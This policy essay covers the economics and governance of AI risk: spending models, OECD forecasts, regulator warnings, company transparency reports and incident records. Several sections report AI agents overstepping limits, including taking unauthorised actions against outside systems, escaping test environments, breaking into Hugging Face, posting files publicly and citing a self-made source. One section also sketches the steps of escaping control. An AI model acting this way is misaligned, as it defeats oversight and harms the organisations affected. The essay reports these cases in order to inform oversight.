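Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

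s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption).

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give 1.8%. Jones's full baseline gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, without counting future generations. It assumes that the extinction risk is 1%, that enough spending could remove half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

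Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Halving the baseline risk lowered the best amount to 8.3%, while doubling the risk raised it to 23.2%. Jones's model gives the opposite result from Growiec and Prettner's because in his model the money reduces the risk that people are worried about.

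The effectiveness of spending may be the weakest input. There is no good evidence on what a year's GDP would buy in AI safety, and the field has too few trained researchers to absorb 8% of GDP quickly. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari noted huge uncertainty about the parameters but praised Jones for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data. Jones suggests that further work consider taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would address the externality directly.

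Some philosophers argue for much more spending on catastrophic risk because extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

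### Precaution and limits on risk

The precautionary principle offers a different way to make decisions when probabilities are unknown. In the version that governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Rio conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it.

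Precaution is most attractive when a mistake would be permanent. But a government can't use it to decide how much safety is enough, and delaying AI would also harm people if it would have cured diseases. Delay may not even reduce the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, cites research in which faster technological progress lowers existential risk because it brings safety sooner. The paper also points out that much of this work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have.

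A government could instead set a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company creates at, for example, 1% a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both to enforce such a cap and to keep delays short enough that rivals don't catch up. The answer depends on how much protection comes from safety research, which nobody has measured.

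In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take a laboratory about 17 months if it used all its computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. The government can meet both the safety requirement and the limit on delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

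A laboratory benefits from the delay because its computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so if a laboratory spends the first year on safety, its original development path then takes one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. One such plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

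Those figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, whereas in Tan's model the rival reacts. Even an 8% chance of permanently losing control of AI would be extraordinarily high by the standards of any other technology.

### OECD guidance and the limits of pricing

The OECD's advice on valuing lives applies some of this theory to ordinary policy work. It tells analysts to adjust for income growth and to discount future benefits at rates from national or international guidelines. It also recommends testing how far the result depends on key assumptions, especially when the stakes are high. For the $10 billion rule, such a test would show that the result depends heavily on the probability.

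The OECD recommends against adjusting the value of a statistical life for the type of risk, because it found too little evidence for doing so. A death in a pandemic that kills 100 million people therefore counts the same as a death from air pollution. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary safety rules, but the number of deaths doesn't capture the loss of a functioning society. The value is also based on people's choices about small risks, while Martin and Pindyck's work suggests that very large losses change what money is worth to the survivors.

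By default, the OECD also scales the value per life to a country's average income, so a country with half the income gets half the value. This reflects what people can afford, but in a global calculation it makes a programme that saves lives in rich countries look better than one that saves as many in poor countries. The OECD does allow a single value for some policies that affect several countries, such as climate policies.

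The clearer liability rules the OECD wants for AI would help victims of ordinary accidents, but a small developer would still not have enough assets to pay for a catastrophe.

The main argument for economic reasoning is that governments cannot reduce every risk at once. A ministry that refuses to compare pandemic monitoring with flood defences still chooses between them when it sets its budget, and it may favour protection against whichever disaster happened last. Putting numbers on both at least lets outsiders challenge the assumptions. The results don't always favour industry, as Jones's figures show.

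The main argument against cost-benefit analysis is that it favours what people can price. A company can document what a safety test costs, but officials can only guess at the benefit and may be tempted to leave it out. The analysis also barely captures some harms. If people gradually handed control of the economy and government to AI systems, output might rise without anyone dying, so a standard analysis could show a gain.

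O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI within a growth-oriented economic system is likely to increase the danger. They want governments to cap resource use, treat AI as a commons and favour tools over autonomous agents. Their diagnosis fits the theory of externalities and races, but slower growth would not by itself end a race between governments that want AI for military reasons.

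## Economic forecasts and loss scenarios

When nobody can measure the probability of a shock, forecasters at the OECD and similar bodies assume that it happens and calculate its effect on output over the next two or three years. Finance ministries use these calculations when they plan budgets, so how the models treat AI can affect what governments prepare for.

The OECD publishes its main forecast, the *Economic Outlook*, twice a year, with shorter updates in between. The edition of 4 December 2026 presents AI mainly as a source of growth. The OECD also considers what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI companies, or if AI-related failures and attacks disrupted the US economy.

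### The December forecast and its downside scenario

The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). Investment in AI is part of the reason. TASS's *OECD raises 2026 global GDP growth forecast to 3.2%* (2026) quotes the OECD as saying that US digital investment is well above its dot-com peak as a share of GDP. The forecast for the next two years depends on that investment continuing and on the effects of war in the Middle East fading. The OECD also assumes that energy production in the Gulf will keep recovering and that prices will fall as futures markets imply, according to Ekonomist's *OECD'den yeni rapor* (2026).

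These forecasts can change quickly. In June, the OECD forecast growth of 2.8% in 2026 in the more optimistic of its two scenarios, as Fortune (2026) reported. It raised the figure to 2.9% in September and 3.2% in December, a total increase of 0.4 percentage points in six months.

In the downside scenario, energy stays expensive, share prices fall, and borrowing costs rise because investors demand a higher return for taking risks. The OECD calculates that together these would lower world growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027, to about 2.6%, and by about 0.6 points in 2028, to about 2.7%. By 2028 the world economy would be roughly 1.3% smaller than in the main forecast, a loss of about $1.5 trillion a year if world output is around $120 trillion.

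AI affects this scenario through share prices. A few large companies do most of the investing, and they also invest in, lend to and buy from one another. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Both companies look healthier because one has raised money and the other has sold more, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer's revenue then falls short of expectations, the chipmaker loses a customer and much of its investment at the same time. According to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026), the OECD warns that such trouble could spread to heavily indebted investors, private lending funds and banks.

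Revenue from AI could well disappoint. In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60% and 75% of adults use AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, noted in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) that most firms that have adopted AI have not reorganised their work around it. Lenders also seem worried. Al Bayan's *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* (2026) reports that insurance against default has become more expensive for large American AI companies relative to other companies with good credit ratings.

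The International Monetary Fund also warned in October that a shortfall in AI profits could badly damage the world economy, according to *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy* (Hale, 2026). Sweden's central bank said in November that the rapid, debt-financed expansion of AI had increased risks to financial stability worldwide. The institutions giving these warnings follow the same markets and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent warnings would be.

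The 0.7-point figure also includes the effect of expensive energy. In September the OECD had reached the same 0.7 points for 2027 with a somewhat different set of shocks, including severe weather and rising government bond yields, according to NDTV Profit's *OECD Nudges Up 2026 Global Growth To 2.9% On AI Surge* (2026). Neither total shows how much damage an AI crash would do alone. Scarpetta called the December scenario "pretty doom and gloom" but said it was not a prediction.

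The danger in this scenario is that AI earns too little. Expert panels worry more about AI becoming highly capable before anyone can reliably control it. A market crash might temporarily reduce that risk by leaving developers less money for computing power, but it could also lead them to cut their safety teams, so the net effect is hard to predict.

### AI-related disruption in the United States

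The OECD separately modelled AI-linked disruption in the United States. The scenarios ranged from business software failures to cyber attacks on infrastructure, with losses of $11 billion to $85 billion, according to Okaz (2026), a Saudi newspaper relaying a report in The Guardian.

Press reports differ on what this range covers. Dagens PS's *Se upp i globalfonderna* (2026), a Swedish article for global-fund investors, presents the same figures as the possible cost of an AI-driven market crash. This is very unlikely to be right, because American shares are worth well over $50 trillion and a fall of only 1% would wipe out more than $500 billion. The article also gives the 0.7-point loss of world growth, which would amount to more than $800 billion in 2027 alone.

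The account in Okaz also fits better with HuffPost Greece's *Προειδοποίηση ΟΟΣΑ*, which draws partly on the Financial Times. The HuffPost article reports an OECD warning that a cyber attack on critical infrastructure could cost tens of billions per incident. The top of the range is therefore probably the cost of one serious attack, and the bottom is probably the cost of a software failure. These accounts don't say how long the OECD assumed the systems would be down or how likely it thought each event was.

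The United States produces about $31 trillion of goods and services a year. A loss of $85 billion is just under 0.3% of that, or roughly one day's output, and $11 billion is about three hours' worth. The larger loss would be serious for the country and ruin some companies, but it would be hard to see in a chart of US GDP.

The damage could grow if an attack hit the banks. According to the OECD, the harm could spread to the rest of the economy if depositors withdrew their money or banks cut back their lending. For example, an attack might shut down a small bank's payment system for three days. When the bank reopened, worried customers might move their savings elsewhere, forcing it to sell assets and stop making new loans. Customers of other banks that use the same software might then do the same, even though nobody had attacked those banks. Scarpetta said that large financial institutions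 may be well protected, but attacks on smaller firms or banks could have spillover effects.

Al Bayan reports that the OECD wants governments to help small firms adopt AI, strengthen competition and prepare for possible job losses. More AI in small firms could raise productivity, but it would also give attackers more systems to exploit, often in companies without security staff. Adoption and security are compatible if governments fund both. Scarpetta also called for closer co-operation between public authorities and AI developers, who know best what their models can do.

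The OECD accepts that the cost of AI-related cyber incidents is hard to estimate. Even for ordinary cybercrime, published estimates vary widely, and some of the largest come from companies that sell security products. The range of $11 billion to $85 billion is best read as the cost of a few particular events, not as an upper limit on what AI-related disruption could cost.

### Warnings from financial regulators

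The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that spread across borders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. In December, the OECD's secretary-general described a further disruption to energy supplies as the most immediate risk. The two statements are compatible because the OECD was discussing the whole economy and the FSB only finance.

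Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, reported Bailey's argument that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of an attack. Finding a flaw in a bank's software used to take a skilled person a long time, which limited how many banks a gang could attack at once. If AI reduces the time and skill needed, the same gang can look for flaws in hundreds of banks, and the banks have less time to fix each flaw before somebody uses it.

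The letter asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This is harder to handle than a single incident. A bank whose cloud provider fails can usually switch to a backup, but the backup is little use if it depends on the same provider or if all the other banks are trying to switch at the same time. Ten attacks at once could therefore cost much more than ten attacks at different times.

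A more unusual concern was that AI systems can do damage without any criminal involvement. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the warning followed security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. The OECD likewise noted in December that AI systems can do real damage even while developers are testing them.

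The FSB cannot give orders to banks, so national regulators would have to turn its letter into requirements, for example by making banks show they could operate for a week without their main cloud provider. By early December, authorities in several countries were pressing banks to adopt more advanced encryption sooner, according to HuffPost Greece. The same week, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries at leading technology laboratories posed a significant threat to the encryption that protects sensitive data. Better encryption would help protect customers' data and payments but would do little for a bank whose systems had stopped working.

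### Estimates of productivity gains

The OECD's forecast includes productivity gains from AI of between 0.2% and 0.6%, according to The Business Times. If these are annual rates, as economists usually state such gains, the economy would be about 2% to 6% larger after ten years than without AI.

Such estimates usually start with the tasks people do at work. In a simplified example, AI can help with tasks that make up 40% of the value of all work. Within ten years, firms use it for 30% of those tasks, and it raises output by 30% where they use it. The total gain is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6% over the decade, about 0.35% a year. If firms used AI for 60% of the tasks it can help with, the gain would be about 0.7% a year. A study quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) includes firms' future adoption in each sector as a component and uses country-specific assumptions where possible.

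The way this method is built almost rules out a forecast of very fast growth. Even if AI could help with every task and every firm used it, a 30% gain would add only about 2.7% a year for ten years. Growth could be much faster if AI took over research and kept improving technology, including AI itself, but a calculation based on today's tasks leaves this out. An extra 0.6% a year would take almost 400 years to produce the tenfold rise in output at the top of the UN panel's range of forecasts.

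The low estimates are reasonable for the next two years, since few people use AI daily at work and firms change slowly. They are less useful for judging danger. A government that expects AI to add half a percent a year will probably treat it as an ordinary new technology, like better office software. If AI becomes able to do most research, both the economic gains and the risk of losing control could be far larger than these models allow.

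The estimates also make AI look clearly worth the risk. An attack that cost the United States $85 billion would cancel less than half of one year's gain at the top of the OECD's range. Productivity gains build up from year to year, while the cost of a single attack mostly does not. If these were the only effects of AI, even a serious attack every year would be a poor reason to slow its development.

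### What the models leave out

Economic forecasts count goods and services, so deaths affect them mainly by reducing the number of workers and customers. The table compares the OECD's scenarios with a disaster that kills 100 million people, with each death valued at $2.7 million, the OECD's world average for the value of a statistical life.

| Event | What the figure counts | Size | Compared with $85 billion |
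|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the US range | Economic loss | $11 billion | About one-eighth |
| High end of the US range | Economic loss | $85 billion | The same |
| OECD downside scenario, 2027 and 2028 together | Lost world output | About $2.3 trillion | About 27 times |
| Disaster that kills 100 million people | Value of the lives lost | $270 trillion | About 3,200 times |

On these figures, a 1 in 3,200 chance of the disaster would have the same expected loss as an $85 billion attack that was certain to happen.

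The result is very different if the analyst counts only output. A hundred million people are about 1.2% of the world's population, and if output fell in the same proportion, the loss would be slightly smaller than the 2028 loss in the OECD's downside scenario. A real pandemic would do more economic damage because people would stay at home and businesses would close. But an analyst who measures only GDP could still rank one of the worst disasters in history alongside a stock market slump with high oil prices.

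Counting deaths could greatly increase loss estimates even in the smaller US scenarios. The OECD values an American life at $8.5 million, so 10,000 deaths would add $85 billion. If an attack on the power grid caused $85 billion in economic losses and killed 10,000 people, including the deaths would double the estimated loss.

GDP is also a poor guide to permanent harm. If attackers destroy a power station, the country records the lost electricity as a fall in output and the rebuilding as new output, so growth may be higher than usual the following year. This is a fair picture of a disaster from which people recover, but they would not recover from a permanent loss of control over AI.

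How long an event lasts can matter more than its immediate cost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates three degrees of lost control over AI and calls the mildest "deviation", which covers events that are not severe and persistent enough to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. An AI system that copied itself onto servers around the world might cost only $1 billion in its first month and still be much more dangerous than an attack that costs $85 billion and ends within a week, because nobody could remove the system.

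The OECD's projections have another bias because they end in 2028. A company's spending on a data centre in 2026 raises growth immediately, but if that data centre helps to produce a dangerous system in 2030, the harm falls outside the forecast. Faster AI development therefore looks good unless the market crashes or somebody uses the technology for an attack within the forecast period.

Forecasters have sensible reasons for these limits. The OECD finds it difficult to produce reliable figures even for cyber attacks, which are frequent. Its other simulations can use past oil shocks and market crashes to estimate how households, companies and banks react, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control. The short horizon also suits the forecasts' main readers, who have to set next year's budget and interest rates.

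Those reasons justify leaving catastrophes out of the main forecast, but they are less convincing for the scenarios, because the OECD calls its downside case an illustrative simulation and doesn't need a probability to run it. It could publish a similar simulation of a month without card payments, or of a pandemic several times worse than COVID-19. One objection is that an invented figure would gain credibility from appearing next to a careful forecast, and the confusion over the $85 billion shows that this is a real problem.

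Stress tests avoid some of this difficulty. A regulator can tell a bank or hospital to assume that its main software supplier has failed, then ask which services would stop and how long it would take to restore them. The answers are useful even if nobody knows the probability of the failure or its effect on GDP. Bailey's request that firms prepare for several failures at once is a step toward this approach, as are the exercises in the OECD's procedure for emerging critical risks.

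Such exercises would be harder to design for loss of control, but AI developers' own tests now provide some starting cases. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), takes up the question after several incidents in which autonomous agents escaped their testing environments. In an exercise based on one of these incidents, participants could work out who would notice the escape, who could shut the agent down, and what they would do if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

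## Company reports, incident records and checks on promises

Officials who want realistic cases for such exercises must get most of them from the companies whose systems went wrong. The G7 has tried to make company reporting routine, starting with a code of conduct for AI developers.

### The Hiroshima code and the reports built on it

G7 ministers adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in December 2023. It lists 11 actions for companies, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The code is much more specific about severe harm than the OECD's AI Principles. Under the code, developers should test whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, exploit software flaws, or interfere with critical infrastructure. They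 should also consider whether it could copy itself or train other models, and whether one event could set off a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

The code is vaguer about what a company should do after a bad result. Developers "commit to devote attention" to these dangers "as appropriate", and should not build or release systems in ways that pose "substantial risks". Like "unreasonable" in the AI Principles, "substantial" has no set threshold.

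In the same text, the G7 promised to develop tools for monitoring how companies carry out the code, and later gave that job to the OECD. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI audits among the pilot's participants.

| Date | Step | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | The OECD pilots a draft questionnaire | 20 organisations in 10 countries |
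| February 2025 | The framework opens | 39 questions in seven sections |
| April 2025 | First deadline | 19 reports |
| September 2025 | The OECD publishes its analysis | 20 organisations |
| December 2025 | First round ends | 25 reports |
| May 2026 | The OECD launches version 2.0 | More than 50 pledges to report |
| October 2026 | The OECD publishes the next reports | 31 reports |
| November 2026 | Later submissions | Four more reports |

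Version 2.0 is simpler and is meant to attract smaller organisations. The OECD (2026) explained at the launch that the new version separates companies that develop models from those that build applications and those that only use AI, so that each group can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Reporting is voluntary. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, but nobody audits the answers. The OECD states on its public register that it does not review or verify submissions before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

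### Who reports and who is missing

Of the 31 reports that the OECD published in October 2026, nine came from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. None of the 25 first-round reports had come from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. Japan, which started the process, had supplied more of the earlier reports than any other country. Participation probably depends a good deal on whether a company's government is promoting the framework.

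Few of the newer members are frontier developers. The newer reports include one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and one from a Korean preparatory school. Both organisations may have useful experience of using AI, but neither can say whether a new model would help a terrorist make a virus.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, and Google has also taken part. Meta and xAI have reported in neither. Amazon and the French developer Mistral pledged to use version 2.0, but neither had filed a report under it by the end of November. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025, although the framework's rules call for a new one at least every 12 months. About two-thirds of the organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026.

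Chinese developers such as DeepSeek cannot take part. An organisation has to be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD), or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China is none of these, so the framework excludes some of the world's leading AI companies. Several Western developers are eligible to report but have not done so.

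### What an outsider can check

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers severe risks in some detail. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomy, then rates what it finds. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level, or before further developing one that reaches "Critical".

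Suppose tests put a new model at High for biology. OpenAI adds filters, decides that they reduce the risk "sufficiently", as its rule requires, and releases the model. Outsiders can read the rule and any test results the company publishes, but OpenAI's own employees decide what counts as sufficient, and the company wants to sell the model.

Much of the other evidence is in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and testing. In the system card for one of its models, OpenAI reported findings from tests by METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that study dangerous AI behaviour.

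| What OpenAI reported | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Models rated High or Critical need safeguards | The published rules and later changes to them | Whether a rating was right and the safeguards were good enough |
| Outside groups test some models | Summaries of their findings | Tests they had no time or access to run |
| Major releases usually get a system card | Whether a card exists and when it appeared | Results that OpenAI left out, and models it uses only internally |
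| Senior leaders and a board committee oversee safety | Whether the committee exists | Whether it has ever stopped a release |
| Only staff who need unreleased models can get at them | Very little | Whether the controls would stop a determined thief |
| OpenAI uses incident reports, including other organisations' | Nothing, because the whole answer is "yes" | Which reports it used and what it changed |

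An outsider can check that a document exists more easily than whether it contains enough information, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI reported that its system cards provide general information about its training data while protecting trade secrets. The system card for two of its models listed public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM is a research centre that scores developers on what they disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this list a zero for explaining how the company acquires data.

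Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is harder to use, because most of its answers direct readers to sections of the company's Transparency Hub. The hub may well contain more detail than OpenAI's answers, but Anthropic can edit those pages at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company told the OECD in April 2025.

A report can also go out of date without becoming false. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework, the set of rules behind the High and Critical levels, remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work equally well, but someone who read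 only the framework would not know that anything had changed.

### What the OECD and Brookings found

The most critical review of the first round came from researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and held interviews. They found most answers in the reports high-level and hard to verify. For example, companies described their attempts to make models misbehave but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out.

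The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about specific models, and one focused more on its models. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could find a general safety policy in one report and test procedures for a single product in the other.

This was partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how. But Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, relying instead on documents they had written for other purposes. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design the framework submitted a report.

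The OECD was more positive. *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 organisations to volunteer. In a summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, OECD staff noted that developers of highly capable models had set ability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods. They also saw signs of a "cultural shift" in which transparency was becoming the norm, although 20 volunteers are weak evidence for such a shift.

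Both reviews found that writing a report could be useful inside an organisation, because lawyers, engineers and executives had to agree on who was responsible for what and sometimes found gaps. This may be the framework's most practical effect so far. However, the evidence comes mainly from people who chose to take part, and a clearer division of responsibility does not necessarily make a model safer.

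Organisations also wrote for different readers. OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose intended audiences included international bodies and policymakers. Bogen and colleagues say some small firms treated the exercise partly as advertising. A company writing for customers has less reason to describe its failures than one writing for safety researchers.

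Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from reporting. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But a careful company gets little credit if readers can't tell its report from a careless company's. Version 2.0 partly addresses this by adding tick-box answers, which let the OECD count how many organisations follow a practice without ranking them.

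OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, introduced the results of the second round. A fuller analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

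That last figure is worrying, because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on its access. A model that is safe as a chatbot could still wipe a hospital's records if someone connected it to the database with permission to delete files. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess their systems this way without reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework.

### How the OECD monitors incidents

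The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on news articles rather than company reports. Its software collects the articles, groups those about the same event, and classifies the event as an incident, a hazard or background information, following the definitions that Perset and Aranda proposed. An AI system summarises each event and explains its classification. The OECD warns that none of this represents its official views.

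In December 2025, OpenAI announced that its coming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies this as a hazard. The classification is reasonable, but it depended on OpenAI's announcement. OECD's monitor would have had nothing to record if a rival had an equally dangerous model and did not disclose it.

The monitor has logged thousands of events, far more than other records. The AI Incident Database, a separate project whose editors review cases that people submit, recorded 233 for 2024. Neither number measures how much harm AI does. A rise can mean that AI caused more harm, that more people used it, or that reporters paid more attention to it. A minor mistake by a famous company is also more likely to make the news than a serious failure at an obscure supplier.

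The OECD also published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria, including what happened, what kind of system was involved and who was harmed. If regulators in several countries adopted it, they could spot patterns, such as the same supplier's software failing in a French hospital and a Japanese one. But the framework is useful only for incidents that somebody reports, and it does not require anyone to report them.

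### Near misses and events that have never happened

Near misses inside laboratories are the largest gap in incident records based on news. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or unauthorised ways. None had serious consequences. In one, a model being tested could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. In another, agents had trouble sharing files with each other, and one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

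Reporters could not cover these cases while they were secret, and later reports appear to disagree about when one of them happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the invented source to October 2025. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes what seems to be the same case but dates it to May 2026. Either way, months passed before anyone outside OpenAI could count it. A chart of cases by publication date would show a jump in September 2026 because OpenAI published six on one day.

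OpenAI had already been criticized for being slow to disclose a more serious incident, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also taken months to disclose incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for what developers should disclose.

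Under its new policy, OpenAI will report some cases even if nobody was harmed, including unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and AI systems co-ordinating with one another without instructions. These reports should provide better information about near misses than news coverage can, but the company still decides which cases to publish. It also warned that the first six cases did not show how often its models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

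Calculating a rate requires a complete count of the cases and the number of times they could have happened. Six escapes in 1,000 test runs would be alarming, while six in a billion might mostly show that the company was good at noticing them. Outsiders currently have neither number, and companies don't always provide them when asked. Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised environment. In a September letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), he complained that the company had not answered or released its logs. Detailed logs might expose weaknesses to attackers, but that is a poor reason to withhold a simple count.

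Even a complete record would not give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and about 35% of the time if it were 10%. By the usual 95% standard in statistics, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above roughly 26%. These figures hold only if the chance stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely when developers keep releasing more capable systems.

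Records of near misses can show how often the early steps toward a disaster occur. To cause a lasting loss of control, an agent might have to escape its test environment, avoid detection, obtain computing power elsewhere and survive attempts to shut it down. Good records could show how often agents manage the first step, and perhaps the second. But multiplying the chances of all four steps as if they were unrelated could understate the danger, because an agent skilled enough to escape might also be unusually good at hiding.

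### Checking the Seoul commitments and government promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level, which is a stronger promise than any in the Hiroshima code.

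It is fairly easy to check whether a company has published a framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But the frameworks mostly cover dangers that companies already know about, such as hacking and help with weapons, and include little on how to discover new ones. Their precautions against loss of control are much less developed than those against misuse. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which a company can define after seeing the test results.

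Companies also revise their frameworks, often without publishing a list of changes and the reasons for them. If a developer raises a threshold, readers can't tell from the new wording whether better tests showed that the old one was too strict or a profitable model was about to cross it.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. Anthropic has disclosed a model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Not releasing a model is by itself weak evidence that a company is keeping its Seoul promise, because the company might be holding it back for other reasons, such as high running costs or a better model that is nearly ready.

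Some outside groups grade companies more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks reviewers to grade companies in six areas. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade and came first in five areas, helped by its transparency, research, governance and relatively well-established safety framework. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

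xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last. None of them appears in the OECD's register of company reports, so the register alone gives too favourable a picture of the industry. The index has its own bias, because it gives credit for transparency. A company that took great care but published little would probably do badly. The grades are better evidence of what companies disclose and how they organise safety work than of how likely their models are to cause a disaster.

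Researchers also check whether governments keep their promises. After each summit, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects some of the leaders' commitments and gives each member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply. The group averages these scores and converts them to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%. A sister group does the same for the G20. Compliance has averaged roughly 75% for the G7 and somewhat less for the G20.

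The conversion makes the results sound better than they are. Suppose that, on one promise, four of the G7's eight participants (counting the European Union) comply fully, three comply partly and one does nothing. The average score is 0.375, which becomes 69%, although only half of them kept the promise. Governments that had only made a start on each promise would get 50%.

Governments can also score highly for keeping a promise that doesn't depend on companies changing what they do. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 promised to work on tools for monitoring companies, and the OECD's framework largely fulfils that promise. Every G7 government could reasonably get +1 for it even if no AI company had changed how it tests a model.

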